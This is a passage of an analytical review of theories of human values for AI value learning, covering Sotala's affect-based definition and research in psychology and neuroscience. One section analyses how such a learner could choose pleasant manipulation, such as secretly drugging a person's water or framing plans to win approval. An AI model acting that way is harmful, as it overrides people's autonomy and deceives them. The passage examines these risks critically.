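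For morality, he turns to the social intuitionist model, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt published in 2001. In this model, a moral judgment usually comes from a quick intuition that something is good or bad, and the person looks for reasons afterwards. Rationalist models instead treat moral judgments as conclusions that people reach by reasoning. Haidt's best-known illustration is a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception. Most people immediately call it wrong and then offer reasons, such as birth defects, that the details of the story rule out.

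An intuition of this kind fits easily into Sotala's definition. The concept of incest carries a strong negative feeling, perhaps because people evolved an aversion to sex with those they grew up with. That feeling produces the judgment that incest is wrong.

The "social" part of the model concerns how culture shapes intuitions. Haidt suggests that children can develop many kinds of intuition and gradually lose those their culture neglects, much as they lose the ability to hear sound distinctions their language doesn't use. They may also permanently absorb their peers' norms between the ages of about 9 and 15. Customs shape intuitions too. In Orissa, India, temples have zones of increasing purity, with dogs and foreigners allowed near the entrance and only the Brahmin priest in the inner sanctum. A child who has to behave correctly in each zone needs concepts that link behaviour to purity,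 and Sotala thinks these may make it easier to learn more abstract ideas with a similar structure, such as sacredness.

*Value Internalization* (2024) similarly argues that differences between physical environments are unlikely to explain all the variation in what people find rewarding, because the importance of a goal often depends on culture. Even within one video game, players may try to get the highest score, finish as fast as possible or explore every corner. If other people supply many of the rewards, a value learner has to study Ruth's upbringing and friends as well as the streets she walks down.

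### The value learner Sotala sketches

The proposed system would first map a person's sources of reward. For Ruth, these might include food, pain, the feelings that come with her emotions, and her moral intuitions. Sotala also mentions a theory that people have universal needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness. He doesn't expect his list to be complete, but thinks an AI with a suitable definition of a source of reward could find the rest.

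The system would then map Ruth's concepts and the affect attached to each, and use the map to rank outcomes. Living near the river might rank above living near Mill Lane, and living near her sister above both. Sotala says only that the ranking would use mechanisms similar to the brain's, and gives no formula for combining the affect of "near my sister" with that of "a long way to work".

Some outcomes, such as moving to a floating city, will be too unfamiliar to evaluate from the map alone. The system would then simulate how much reward Ruth would receive from living there and use the result to estimate how she would come to value it.

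Ruth's values may also conflict. Haidt observes that abortion may feel wrong when someone thinks about the fetus and right when they think about the woman, and that people mull over such cases until one side feels right. Sotala suspects that a value learner could predict which values Ruth would settle on after reflection, though the result might depend on the order in which she considered the questions. The system could also prompt her to consider cases she had overlooked. If she could settle on any of several sets of values, the system might nudge her towards the one that was easiest to satisfy, provided that her present values endorsed being nudged.

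Finally, the system would evaluate its own actions by the same standard as any other outcome. If it considered rewriting Ruth's brain to give her more reward, it would check whether a world in which it did that was acceptable under her values. If that world was not acceptable, the system could not go ahead. Sotala took part of this idea from Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents, which choose the actions that a person would approve of.

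### Sotala's verdict on his own account

Sotala added an evaluation after an anonymous reviewer pointed out that the paper lacked one. He judged that the account handled differences between people's values and changes in those values well, because people receive different rewards and the brain continually updates its value function. It could also represent any kind of value, since any concept, conscious or not, could carry affect.

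But he conceded that the account was not specific enough to make any novel predictions, and left this to later work. He had made the same complaint about Sezener's framework, and both are vague because they are so flexible. If any concept can acquire any feeling from any source of reward, it is hard to find an observation that would contradict the account.

Sotala also noted that his account would not have predicted that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgments in moral dilemmas. Dual-process models of morality, which give unemotional reasoning a larger role, had correctly predicted this. He had not looked at the neuroscience in depth, so he did not know whether the processes he described belonged to one learning mechanism in the brain or several.

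Finally, Sotala admitted that the account can represent higher-order desires but doesn't explain why people act against them. An addict's wish to quit could take the form of negative affect around the concept of being a drug user, or positive affect around the concept of quitting, yet the addict takes the drug anyway. To explain this, Sotala suggested adding separate mental modules, some working towards short-term reward and others towards long-term reward, with the short-term modules sometimes overpowering the long-term ones.

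He later built a different model around that suggestion. Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, treats a mind as a collection of subagents with different goals. One post in the series, *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, discusses akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment, using the example of someone who checks their phone whenever they are bored, although they know that letting their mind wander would be more valuable. On one neuroscientific model, brain systems send competing "bids" for action to the basal ganglia. These bids can suppress one another until one is strong enough for its action to go ahead. An old habit may therefore win until the person has practiced a new one enough for its bid to be stronger.

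This explains Pete's lapses better than the 2016 account did. Seeing the open box triggers a strong bid from a habit, while his concern for his health produces a weaker one. But the new model gives an AI no reason to favour his health over the habit. Sotala describes such cases as disagreements where some subsystems favour a change but others remain unconvinced, so the system's overall judgment is to keep the old behaviour. He also says evolution and culture set the weight of each bid in ways that tend to promote genetic fitness. A bid's strength is therefore a poor guide to how much it should matter to someone who wants to help Pete.

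### Why feeling should count as value

Even if Sotala is right that affect encodes a learned forecast of reward, an AI acting for Ruth would still need a reason to aim at the concepts with positive affect. He derives reward from fitness and value from reward, and one could choose any of the three as the target. Hardly anyone would want an AI to maximise their number of descendants, and an AI that maximised reward would have an obvious motive to drug people. Values are the most attractive target because they include concepts such as freedom and honesty, but that is a judgment about which target is best, and it doesn't follow from the theory of reinforcement learning. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it is a normative assumption.

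The evolutionary origin of these feelings might even count against them. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024) examines what evolutionary debunking arguments, which challenge values by appealing to their evolutionary origins, mean for AI alignment. Applied to Sotala's account, the argument would be that if the concept of a stranger carries negative feeling because wariness once kept people alive, that feeling is no evidence that strangers deserve it.

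Sotala could reply that there is nothing for the feeling to be wrong about. In *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?* (Creighton, 2019), he says that "there isn't really any true fact of which values are correct", or of the correct way to combine them, and that we should look for an approach as many people as possible could accept. This avoids the debunking objection, but it also means that his definition can't be the correct target for a value learner, only one that people might agree on. Creighton reports that Sotala regards the definition as preliminary and expects questions about how to interpret values to remain after researchers have answered all the empirical ones.

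*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* distinguishes two senses of learning. In the first, a system learns if its behaviour adapts to its surroundings. In the second, it learns *about* something, which requires a representation that it revises to match the thing. Ruth's feelings about Mill Lane adapt, but it is a further question whether they are also evidence about something, such as what is good for her. If they are, a value learner should treat them as fallible data. If her feelings simply are her values, they can't be mistaken, and her dread of the station has the same standing as her love for her sister.

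In the research Sotala draws on, "wanting" is close to appetite or craving, while "liking" is closer to the enjoyment of a taste. He bases his definition mainly on liking because the values that matter most seem to involve it, while wanting without liking looks more like an unwelcome compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture based on intuition.

The intuition works well for a smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes, but less well for someone who visits a difficult relative every week, dislikes every visit and would be ashamed to stop. Saying that she likes the concept of being a loyal niece changes the meaning of "liking" from enjoying an experience to feeling good about an idea, and a smoker may also feel good about the idea of a cigarette.

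The theory also has an internal problem, because Sotala wants affect both to guide decisions and to pick out what people enjoy. A value function guides decisions by drawing an agent towards states with higher values. Singh and colleagues note a close parallel between this pull and incentive motivation, which is much nearer to wanting than to liking. If affect encodes the value function, we would expect it to follow what people are drawn towards, including their compulsions. But Sotala himself separates liking from wanting because the two can differ. He partly recognises this difficulty, allowing that affect may not contain the whole value function.

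For Pete, the preference for liking settles nothing, because he both likes doughnuts and wants them.

### Whether the design would favour pleasant manipulation

Simulating future reward is the riskiest part of the design. Suppose the system is considering three ways to deal with Ruth's fear, with these invented scores.

| Plan | How Ruth feels about it now | Daily reward once she lives with it |
|---|---|---|
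| Persuade the council to light Mill Lane | +4 | +3 |
| Arrange therapy in which she practises walking there | −2 | +6 |
| Secretly put a drug in her water that removes all fear | −9 | +8 |

A system that relied on simulated reward would choose the drug, and Ruth might be delighted once she had taken it. In a similar case, an AI stimulates people's brains to keep them happy. Creighton reports that Sotala counts this as a failure because it ignores competing values such as freedom.

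The design's safeguard blocks the drug because Ruth's present values include strong feelings against secret drugging. This is an advantage over a system that only maximises reward. But if the system requires her present feelings about every plan to be positive, it also rules out the therapy, which she dreads but would probably be glad to have had. If it lets future reward outweigh mild dislike, it needs a rule for how much dislike is too much, and Sotala doesn't give one.

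One defence of the therapy is that Ruth feels differently about different descriptions of it. "Standing in Mill Lane in a panic" feels awful, while "getting over the robbery" feels good. Sotala's theory predicts this, since affect attaches to concepts and varies with context. But a drug that removes fear is also a way of "getting over the robbery", so the system's answer may depend on which concept it uses to describe its plan. A system that ranks outcomes partly by simulated reward would have a reason to choose the description that Ruth feels better about.

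The safeguard is also weakest when the AI comes up with an action that no human has encountered. Ruth has no learned feelings about such an action, except through the familiar concepts it resembles. Sotala's method for unfamiliar outcomes is to simulate how much reward she would get from living with them. If the system also applied that method to its own actions, the safeguard would allow a new and very pleasant form of manipulation.

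## Whether the psychology and neuroscience support that definition

A system that simulated how Ruth would feel about a plan would rely on Sotala's account of where feelings come from and what they do. He built that account from other people's research, and some parts have much better evidence than others.

### Whether feeling guides choice

Sotala supports the link between affect and behaviour partly with surveys. In one, high-school students' feelings about the images they associated with health-related behaviours predicted how often they engaged in those behaviours. In another, American adults' feelings about nuclear power predicted their support for it, independently of their general worldview. Surveys like these can't show that the feeling came first, since people may come to like the idea of smoking because they smoke.

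The psychologist Paul Slovic and his collaborators proposed that people often judge something by their overall good or bad feeling about it instead of weighing its pros and cons. They called this the affect heuristic and published an experiment on it in 2000. If the same feeling shapes judgements of both risk and benefit, then telling people that nuclear power is riskier than they thought should also make it seem less useful, even if nobody mentions its uses.

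In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 1,552 adults in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. Each then read one kind of message about all three and rated them again.

| Message | Rating it did not address | Predicted change | Average change |
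|---|---|---|---|
| The risks are high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| The benefits are high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The prediction failed for the last message. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may not feel much when they hear that a technology has low benefits, or that they know useless technologies are rarely dangerous.

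The main result was a correlation between the two kinds of change of −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with −0.74 in the original. But each figure comes from only twelve data points, one for each pairing of a message with a technology. These points are average ratings, and averaging removes most of the differences between people. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* reports a similar correlation of −0.85 between average ratings and warns against drawing strong conclusions about individuals from it. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic* found correlations of only −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books in a survey about unlawful file-sharing. A correlation of −0.20 means that one rating accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the other.

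Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither they nor the original researchers showed that one rating influences the other through affect. People may simply understand "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

The replication therefore supports a modest version of Sotala's claim, that a general impression of a concept influences specific judgements about it. If that impression is a feeling, the result also raises a problem for him, because reading about explosions leads people to judge natural gas less useful when its usefulness hasn't changed. A value learner that took people's affect as a measure of what they value would learn the same mistake.

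### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

If affect encodes a value function, it should also depend on what the body needs. As evidence, Sotala cites an experiment by Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009), reported in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*. They taught rats that one tone meant a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea, another meant sugar water and a third meant nothing. They recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a brain region that relays signals about reward. At first, only the sugar tone made these neurons fire strongly.

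The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that depleted their sodium overnight. Laboratory rats almost never run this low on sodium, because their food contains plenty of salt. The next day the rats heard the tones again before tasting any more salt, and the neurons fired at least as strongly for the salt tone as for the sugar tone.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found the same reversal in rats' behaviour. They used about a dozen rats and replaced the tones with metal levers that slid out of the wall. After one lever had been paired with the salt water at least 50 times, the rats turned away from it, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. When that lever first appeared after the injections, they approached it within seconds, then sniffed and nibbled it. Some days later, with their sodium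 restored, they partly went back to avoiding it.

Simple reinforcement learning can't explain this. The calculation that spread Ruth's fear from Mill Lane to the station changes a value only after new experience, so the lever should have stayed repulsive until the rats tasted salt again and found it pleasant. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, propose adding a term for the body's current state:

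pull of the cue = V + log κ

V is the learned value of the cue. The number κ is 1 when the body is in the same state as during training, and it rises as the relevant appetite grows. In the paper's illustration, V settles near −1.3 for a cue that signals something unpleasant. If κ rises to 5, adding log κ (about 1.6) to V makes the pull +0.3, so the animal approaches.

Multiplying V by κ works for ordinary hunger, which makes a neutral or attractive cue more attractive, but here it would give −6.5 and make the lever more repulsive. A negative multiplier would reverse the sign, but it would also reverse the order of preference, so the most disgusting of three salt solutions would become the most attractive. Addition raises all three together and keeps their order.

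Sotala cites the salt experiment as a sign that affect behaves like a value function. As he expected, the experiment shows that an animal's response to a cue changes with its needs. But he also defines values as concepts covering situations in which a person has previously received rewards, and the rats in the experiment had never had a rewarding experience with strong salt. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the result contradicts the view that such desires depend essentially on previously learned values.

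The definition can be repaired by letting affect depend on both a learned association and a present need. The rats had learned that the lever predicts salt, and evolution had presumably equipped them to find salt attractive when they lacked it. A brain that combines the two when the need arises can want something it has only ever disliked. Under this definition, a value learner could not treat affect as a stored number. A map of Ruth's feelings made in an ordinary week might miss what she would want in a bodily state she had never been in.

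It is unclear how often this happens in people. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports a matching reversal in rats' dopamine neurons. Their activity fell below its usual level when the rats tasted salt under normal conditions, and peaked when they tasted it after sodium depletion. But the paper also describes salt as the only food its authors know of that can either punish or reward an animal depending on what its body lacks.

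### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, who worked on all three of the Michigan salt studies, is best known for the distinction between wanting and liking that Sotala relies on. In rats, researchers measure liking by movements such as licking the paws and sticking out the tongue, and wanting by how eagerly the animal approaches a reward or its cue.

The salt experiments do not separate wanting from pleasure, because both rose together. When Robinson and Berridge's rats tasted the salt, they showed about forty times as many signs of pleasure as before. Zhang and colleagues describe an amphetamine experiment that provides better evidence. Rats learned that a first cue came before a second cue, which came before sugar. The first cue was the earliest signal of the sugar, the second produced the most eager approach, and the sugar gave the pleasure. Some rats then received repeated large doses of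 amphetamine. A month later, neurons in their ventral pallidum responded more strongly to the second cue, without a matching increase for the first cue or the sugar. The drug had apparently increased wanting while leaving prediction and pleasure much as they were.

Berridge (2023) argues that the brain can create desires even for outcomes that an individual remembers as bad and expects to be bad again. If so, wanting is not a forecast of reward, and Sotala's definition leaves out the brain process that most directly drives behaviour.

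Edmund Rolls, another neuroscientist, disputes the separation. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out his theory that a single specification of what counts as a reward accounts for both the effort to obtain it and the feeling on receiving it. One advantage is that genes would need to specify each goal only once. The paper therefore calls the dissociation "apparent". Rolls's theory is easier to reconcile with Sotala's hope that affect both guides decisions and marks what people enjoy, but it has to explain the amphetamine result.

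Research on people does little to settle the matter. *Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* observes that much of the evidence comes from other animals. In people, researchers often measure wanting by how hard someone will work for something. That is a poor measure for explaining behaviour, because the measure already includes the behaviour to be explained.

Sotala chose liking as the criterion for value partly to exclude compulsions, so addiction is an obvious test of the definition. Although *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* defends the idea that addictive drugs amplify wanting, it reports that there is little evidence that people with addictions usually come to like their drugs less. Their wanting grows, but their liking may not change. The smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes may therefore be less typical than Sotala's argument requires.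 A rule that counts whatever people like would also count a drug that someone with an addiction still likes.

### One value function or several

Sotala writes of "the brain's value function", which implies that the brain has one. Some evidence from brain imaging suggests that it does. Chib, Rangel and colleagues (2009) scanned people while they made decisions about snacks, trinkets and money. In all three cases, activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, rose with the value a person placed on the item. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) pooled 206 imaging studies in *The Valuation System* and found that activity there and in the ventral striatum followed subjective value across many kinds of reward. A common scale would explain how people choose between different kinds of things, such as a sandwich and a cinema ticket.

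Hayden and Niv (2021) dispute this reading in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)*. They argue that brains may compare options without calculating a value for each, and that signals that look like value may instead reflect things that vary with it, such as attention.

Even if there is a common scale, we would still need to know how many systems assign values on it. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist, and others distinguish systems that learn in different ways, and Zhang and colleagues assume that three operate in parallel. Two are the model-free and model-based processes that Muehlhauser and Helm described, often called habitual and goal-directed. The third, a Pavlovian system, makes cues attractive.

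The three systems can produce different responses to the same doughnut. Suppose the bakery switches to a filling that Pete can't stand. Once he learns about the filling, his goal-directed system should stop motivating him to go to the kitchen. He still goes at eleven o'clock out of habit, because the trip has always been rewarding, and the sight of the box still draws him in.

Psychologists have long used a similar test on rats. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. After moderate training, rats then press much less, as if they had the outcome in mind, but after very long training they keep pressing. The evidence for this effect in people is weaker. De Wit and colleagues (2018) tried five times to create habits in people by overtraining them and failed each time.

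There is better evidence that people have separate systems. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave volunteers a game in which each opening choice usually led to one of two screens and occasionally to the other, where they might win money. Sometimes a player won on the screen that their choice rarely led to. A player acting from habit would then repeat the choice because it had come before a win, while a player who planned ahead would switch to the other choice, which led to the winning screen more often. The volunteers' choices showed a mixture of both. The study scanned only 17 people, but many researchers have since found the same mixture with the same task.

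So "the brain's value function" probably doesn't refer to a single thing. Sotala allowed for several mechanisms but didn't say what a learner should do if they conflicted. His definition would have to specify which system's values count, or how to combine them.

### Whether there are stable values to read

All these findings concern how the brain produces a valuation at a given moment. A value learner also needs valuations to remain stable long enough to learn them. Experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave a well-known reason to doubt that they do, because the same people ranked the same bets in opposite orders. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered similar bets to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

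| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 11/12 chance of 12 chips | 1/12 chance of losing 24 | 11 − 2 = 9 |
| Long shot | 2/12 chance of 79 chips | 10/12 chance of losing 5 | 13.2 − 4.2 = 9 |

When offered a safe bet and a long shot, many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, published in 1971, 127 of 173 students (73 per cent) priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) tried to discredit the finding with real money and stricter controls, but confirmed it.

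Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that the preference depends on how they are asked. People pay more attention to the size of the prize when they put a price on a bet, and give more weight to the odds when they choose between bets. A value learner would therefore learn a different ranking depending on whether it watched these people choose or asked them for prices.

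Sotala's definition can accommodate this because it lets affect vary with context, but it doesn't specify which context reveals what someone values. People may also construct their preferences less in ordinary life. The bets are unfamiliar and equally good on average, so a slight shift in emphasis can change which one people choose. Changing the form of the question would be less likely to make Ruth indifferent to her sister.

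Choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that the option they chose has been swapped for another, suggests that people also have a weak grasp of preferences they have just expressed. In an experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to choose between photographs in fifteen pairs, and swapped the chosen photograph three times. Participants noticed about 13 per cent of the swaps immediately. Including everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something raised the figure to at most 26 per cent.

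The same group later tested supermarket shoppers with jam and tea, who detected fewer than a third of the swaps. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, also tested moral opinions, using a questionnaire that reversed the meaning of two of each person's answers while they were filling it in. When asked to explain their views, 69 per cent of the 160 participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued for it.

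These results are weaker evidence against Sotala's definition than against learning values by interviewing people, because he allows affect to attach to concepts without a person's awareness. People can also fail to remember which of two strangers they preferred and still have firm values about things that matter.

In a follow-up, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2014) let people choose again after the swaps. People now tended to prefer the face they had wrongly been told they chose. This result is more worrying for anyone who wants to measure values without changing them, because a system that showed Ruth a mistaken summary of her values and asked her to explain them might help make the summary true.

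### Whether people have reasons for their moral judgements

Sotala's treatment of morality relies on Haidt's social intuitionist model. The best-known evidence for that model is how people react to the story of the siblings Julie and Mark. Some people who condemn the siblings run out of reasons but don't change their minds. Haidt, Björklund and Murphy described this effect, which they called moral dumbfounding, in 2000. Their study had about thirty students and never appeared in a journal, which is thin support for such an influential idea.

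Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) challenged it in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*. In the story, the siblings suffer no harm, so an interviewer can dismiss any reason that mentions harm. Royzman and colleagues found that many people don't believe that the siblings were unharmed. Others think that incest is wrong whatever its consequences, which is a reason even if an interviewer refuses to accept it. After the researchers excluded everyone who held either view, hardly anyone remained who condemned the siblings without a reason.

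McHugh and colleagues (2020) replied that people can agree with a principle on a questionnaire without basing their judgments on it. When they asked people to state the principle themselves and apply it to other cases, many could not do so consistently, and dumbfounding reappeared. The dispute is therefore partly about how well someone must be able to express a reason before it counts as theirs.

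Sotala's definition is compatible with either answer, because a concept can carry a strong feeling whether that feeling came from a belief or from an evolved aversion. But the source of the feeling affects what a value learner should predict. If people condemn Julie and Mark because they expect hidden harm, good evidence that there was none should soften the judgement, but if the feeling came first, the evidence may make no difference. A learner that recorded only a strongly negative feeling about incest could not predict which would happen, so the definition should include the beliefs behind a feeling as well as its strength.

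### Inheriting psychology's replication problems

Several of these findings, such as the preference reversals, have held up well, but others rest on small samples, a single laboratory or an unpublished manuscript. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) warn AI researchers about this problem in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, noting that systematic studies have found "astonishingly low rates of reproducibility" in several fields. One study they cite, by the Open Science Collaboration (2015), repeated 100 psychology experiments and found statistically significant results in only 36 per cent of the repetitions, compared with 97 per cent of the originals.

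Their concern follows from their own approach in *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016), which proposed giving an AI system a starting model of human values based partly on emotions that humans share with other mammals. An accurate starting model would let the system learn from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. An inaccurate one would lead it to misread those examples, much as the drone flew to the wrong address when its designers swapped two probabilities.

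The risk of error also grows with the number of findings that a model of human values depends on. If it depends on five independent findings, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

Sarma and colleagues propose an organised effort to replicate the findings that matter most for understanding human values. It would concentrate on "linchpin" results, which would greatly increase confidence in a whole body of research if they held up. Anyone could nominate a study on a wiki-style site, and knowledgeable researchers would debate the nominations until they agreed how to proceed. The researchers would register their designs in advance and invite further review after publication. The proposal is short and deliberately open-ended, and doesn't say who would run the project.

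Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that replication can't settle every disagreement, because some are about how to interpret results. They want experts to work through the most important of these in workshops and special journal issues. In one of their examples, some researchers think that emotions come from evolved programs that humans share with other animals, while others, such as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, think that people largely construct emotions through social inference. This dispute bears directly on Sotala, who assumes that emotions group situations by something that mattered in evolution. If Barrett is right, a value learner would have to discover those groupings separately in each culture.

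Sotala's central claim, that affect stores a learned forecast of reward, is a natural candidate for the list. The affect-heuristic experiments changed what people read about a technology, not the rewards they received from it, and the salt experiments used rats. Researchers could test the claim more directly by pairing unfamiliar symbols with payments, stopping the payments, and tracking people's feelings about the symbols. But either result would currently fit Sotala's account, because feelings that faded would look like his instrumental values, feelings that lasted would look like his intrinsic ones, and he hasn't said which symbols should produce which.

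## Other accounts of what human values are

Sotala's definition was one of many. In *Literature Review*, Turchin and Denkenberger collected what 22 authors had written about human values with AI safety in mind, up to the beginning of 2019. They found several theories that were internally consistent but hard to reconcile with one another.

They sorted the theories partly by how long a description of someone's values would be. Some theories need only a few drives, such as survival and reproduction, while others need a table linking every concept to every reward. They also separated theories in which values exist inside the brain from those in which values appear only in behaviour, such as choosing or approving. They even disagreed about whether a definition is possible. Eric Drexler thought nobody could define human values in a way that people would generally accept. Vanessa Kosoy conjectured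 that a simple mathematical theory of imperfect rationality would define them well enough. She noted that astronomers use the sun's centre of mass without deciding exactly which particles belong to the sun.

Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that consistency and experimental support can't identify the correct theory of human values, because rival theories could be equally consistent and well supported. They call for a meta-theory that would also cover how an AI learns values. Their worry is reasonable, but the problem is smaller than the number of theories suggests. One theory may explain which brain circuits produce a desire while another proposes what an AI should serve, and both could be right. Disagreement between theories matters when they would lead a value learner to treat the same person differently.

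### Seven emotional systems

Sarma and Hay divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they use seven emotional systems from a book by Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief, and play. Seeking covers exploration and the search for food or shelter, and panic/grief is the pain of separation. All seven depend largely on brain regions beneath the cortex that humans share with other mammals.

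Sarma and Hay use an example from negotiation theory to show how they think these layers relate. One friend wants to eat Indian food and the other wants Italian. The first wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, so a Thai restaurant suits both. Sarma and Hay suggest that many conflicts between cultures could be like this, with incompatible demands resting on compatible needs. But shared needs can also cause conflict. For example, two colleagues may want to run the same department for the same reason when only one of them can.

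A learner would need neuroscience to set its starting assumptions about human values and a record of human life to refine them. Sarma and Hay imagine an AI that starts with a core of mammalian values and then works through all digitised literature, cinema and online news. They suggest testing the idea by running inverse reinforcement learning on videos of people and of other mammals, then comparing the inferred goals.

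Turchin and Denkenberger object that the seven systems may be an arbitrary choice, since there are other models of animal motivation. They also ask why the list should cover mammals rather than apes or vertebrates. Sarma and Hay have a partial answer, because they intend the list only as a rough first guess and explicitly deny that mammalian values are the same as human values. But the learner has to correct that guess by observing behaviour, and the example of Pete's doughnuts showed how much the correction depends on the learner's model of humans.

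The list also includes rage. Knowing which system is active helps explain why a man wants to send a furious email, but not whether an AI should help him. Sarma and Hay also accept that an AI built this way might not reproduce the values that came from history. Someone's attachment to their religion or native language could be among those lost.

### The circuits behind social instincts

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, also starts with the brain structures beneath the cortex, but he focuses on how their circuits work. He divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem", which starts out knowing almost nothing, and a "Steering Subsystem", whose circuits the genes specify. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this picture and says that a learning machine can learn almost anything, while the steering system determines what it has to learn.

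*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defines an innate drive as a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that sends out reward signals. A desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. World peace and a nap can both be desires. This is close to Sotala's definition, but Byrnes adds that a desire lasts only if it continues to predict reward. On this account, the woman who stayed honest after her parents died must still be getting some reward for her honesty.

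She could get that reward just by thinking. Byrnes uses spiders to explain how. Genes can build a circuit that detects a large spider in view, but not one hidden behind the sofa. If the brain punished people only for seeing spiders, they would soon learn to avoid the punishment by closing their eyes. Byrnes therefore proposes that some learning takes place before the reward signal. A predictor trained on visible spiders also responds to the thought of a hidden one, so the thought becomes unpleasant. In the same way, imagining that other people admire her honesty could reward the woman.

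He suggests that one circuit produces four kinds of social reward, depending on whether we see the other person as a friend and whether that person is thinking about us.

| | They are not thinking about me | They are thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: I want them to be happy | Approval: I want them to like and admire me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: I want them to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

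Byrnes (2026) points out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that an inborn circuit of this kind has no obvious way of telling which pattern of activity means "someone is insulting me", because what a brain has learned about the world does not come with labels. His proposed solution, which he calls a sketch, combines crude visual detectors, learning in the amygdala, and brainstem signals that direct attention.

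To use this account, a learner would need a map of the steering circuits and a description of how a particular person's experience had trained the rest of their brain, and nobody has either. Byrnes describes the neuron groups in his social circuit as hypothesised, and acknowledges that there could just as well have been two, three or seven circuits.

Even a perfect account of human drives wouldn't settle which desires to serve, because the drives have bad effects as well as good ones. Sympathy makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, and people can escape that feeling by helping, by looking away, or by deciding that the friend deserves it. Byrnes also thinks sympathy gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes, much like the plan to drug Ruth's water. He believes the desire for approval usually outweighs this motive. Byrnes could reply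 that understanding a drive doesn't mean endorsing it, and that designers who knew how sympathy worked could anticipate its side effects. But they would still need some other standard for judging which effects were bad.

### Learned influences that depend on context

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner give more weight to what people learn. In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), they argue that values are learned influences on decisions, called shards, and that each shard becomes active in situations like those that formed it.

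Their example is a baby who happens to drink some juice. The sugar triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens whatever processes led to the drink, such as reaching out when juice is in view. As the child learns more about the world, the same influence can guide more elaborate plans, such as going to the kitchen for juice that is out of sight. The child comes to want juice rather than the reward signal it triggered. An adult can therefore turn down a drug that would produce enormous reward, because reward has never strengthened an influence toward taking it.

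The theory accounts for some apparent inconsistencies in what people care about. Someone might ruin an expensive suit to save a child drowning in front of them but not give the price of the suit to save a child far away. In Pope and Turner's view, this person need not be misapplying one general value. The influence that moves people to help may have formed in situations where they could see who was in trouble, and a charity's letter activates it only weakly.

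Mini, Turner and colleagues (2023) found some evidence that learning can produce goals like this. They studied an artificial network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. They found eleven parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by editing those parts. This shows that reward can produce several goals that depend on context, but a maze is much simpler than the situations people learn in.

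A learner that used shard theory would need to observe a person's choices and also know which influences were active in each situation and, ideally, what experiences had formed them. The salt experiments showed that a stored number can't capture an animal's response to a cue. Shard theory extends this point to people, whose motives could change with their memories, surroundings and company.

Byrnes's claim that desires fade when they stop predicting reward is the most serious challenge. If he is right, early influences can't drift far from the reward system that produced them. Pope and Turner can reply that learned influences also affect which rewards a person goes on to receive. For example, a woman who cares about honesty chooses honest friends, who continue to reward her for it. Both mechanisms could operate in the same brain, and it isn't known which matters more. A value learner based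 on Byrnes's account would study the reward circuits more closely, while one based on Pope and Turner's would pay more attention to a person's life history.

Another weakness of shard theory is that it fits almost any behaviour. If someone helps one stranger and ignores the next, a shard theorist can always say that the situations activated different influences. The theory needs independent evidence of which influences exist, such as the editing experiment provided for the maze network.

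### Preferences found in a person's thoughts

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda starts from mental models, the small pictures of the world that people use to think about what to do. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work might imagine arriving wet and arriving dry, and judge the second better. This judgement covers only a couple of details and holds everything else fixed, and Armstrong calls it a *partial preference*. A person has a vast number of these, many of them inconsistent.

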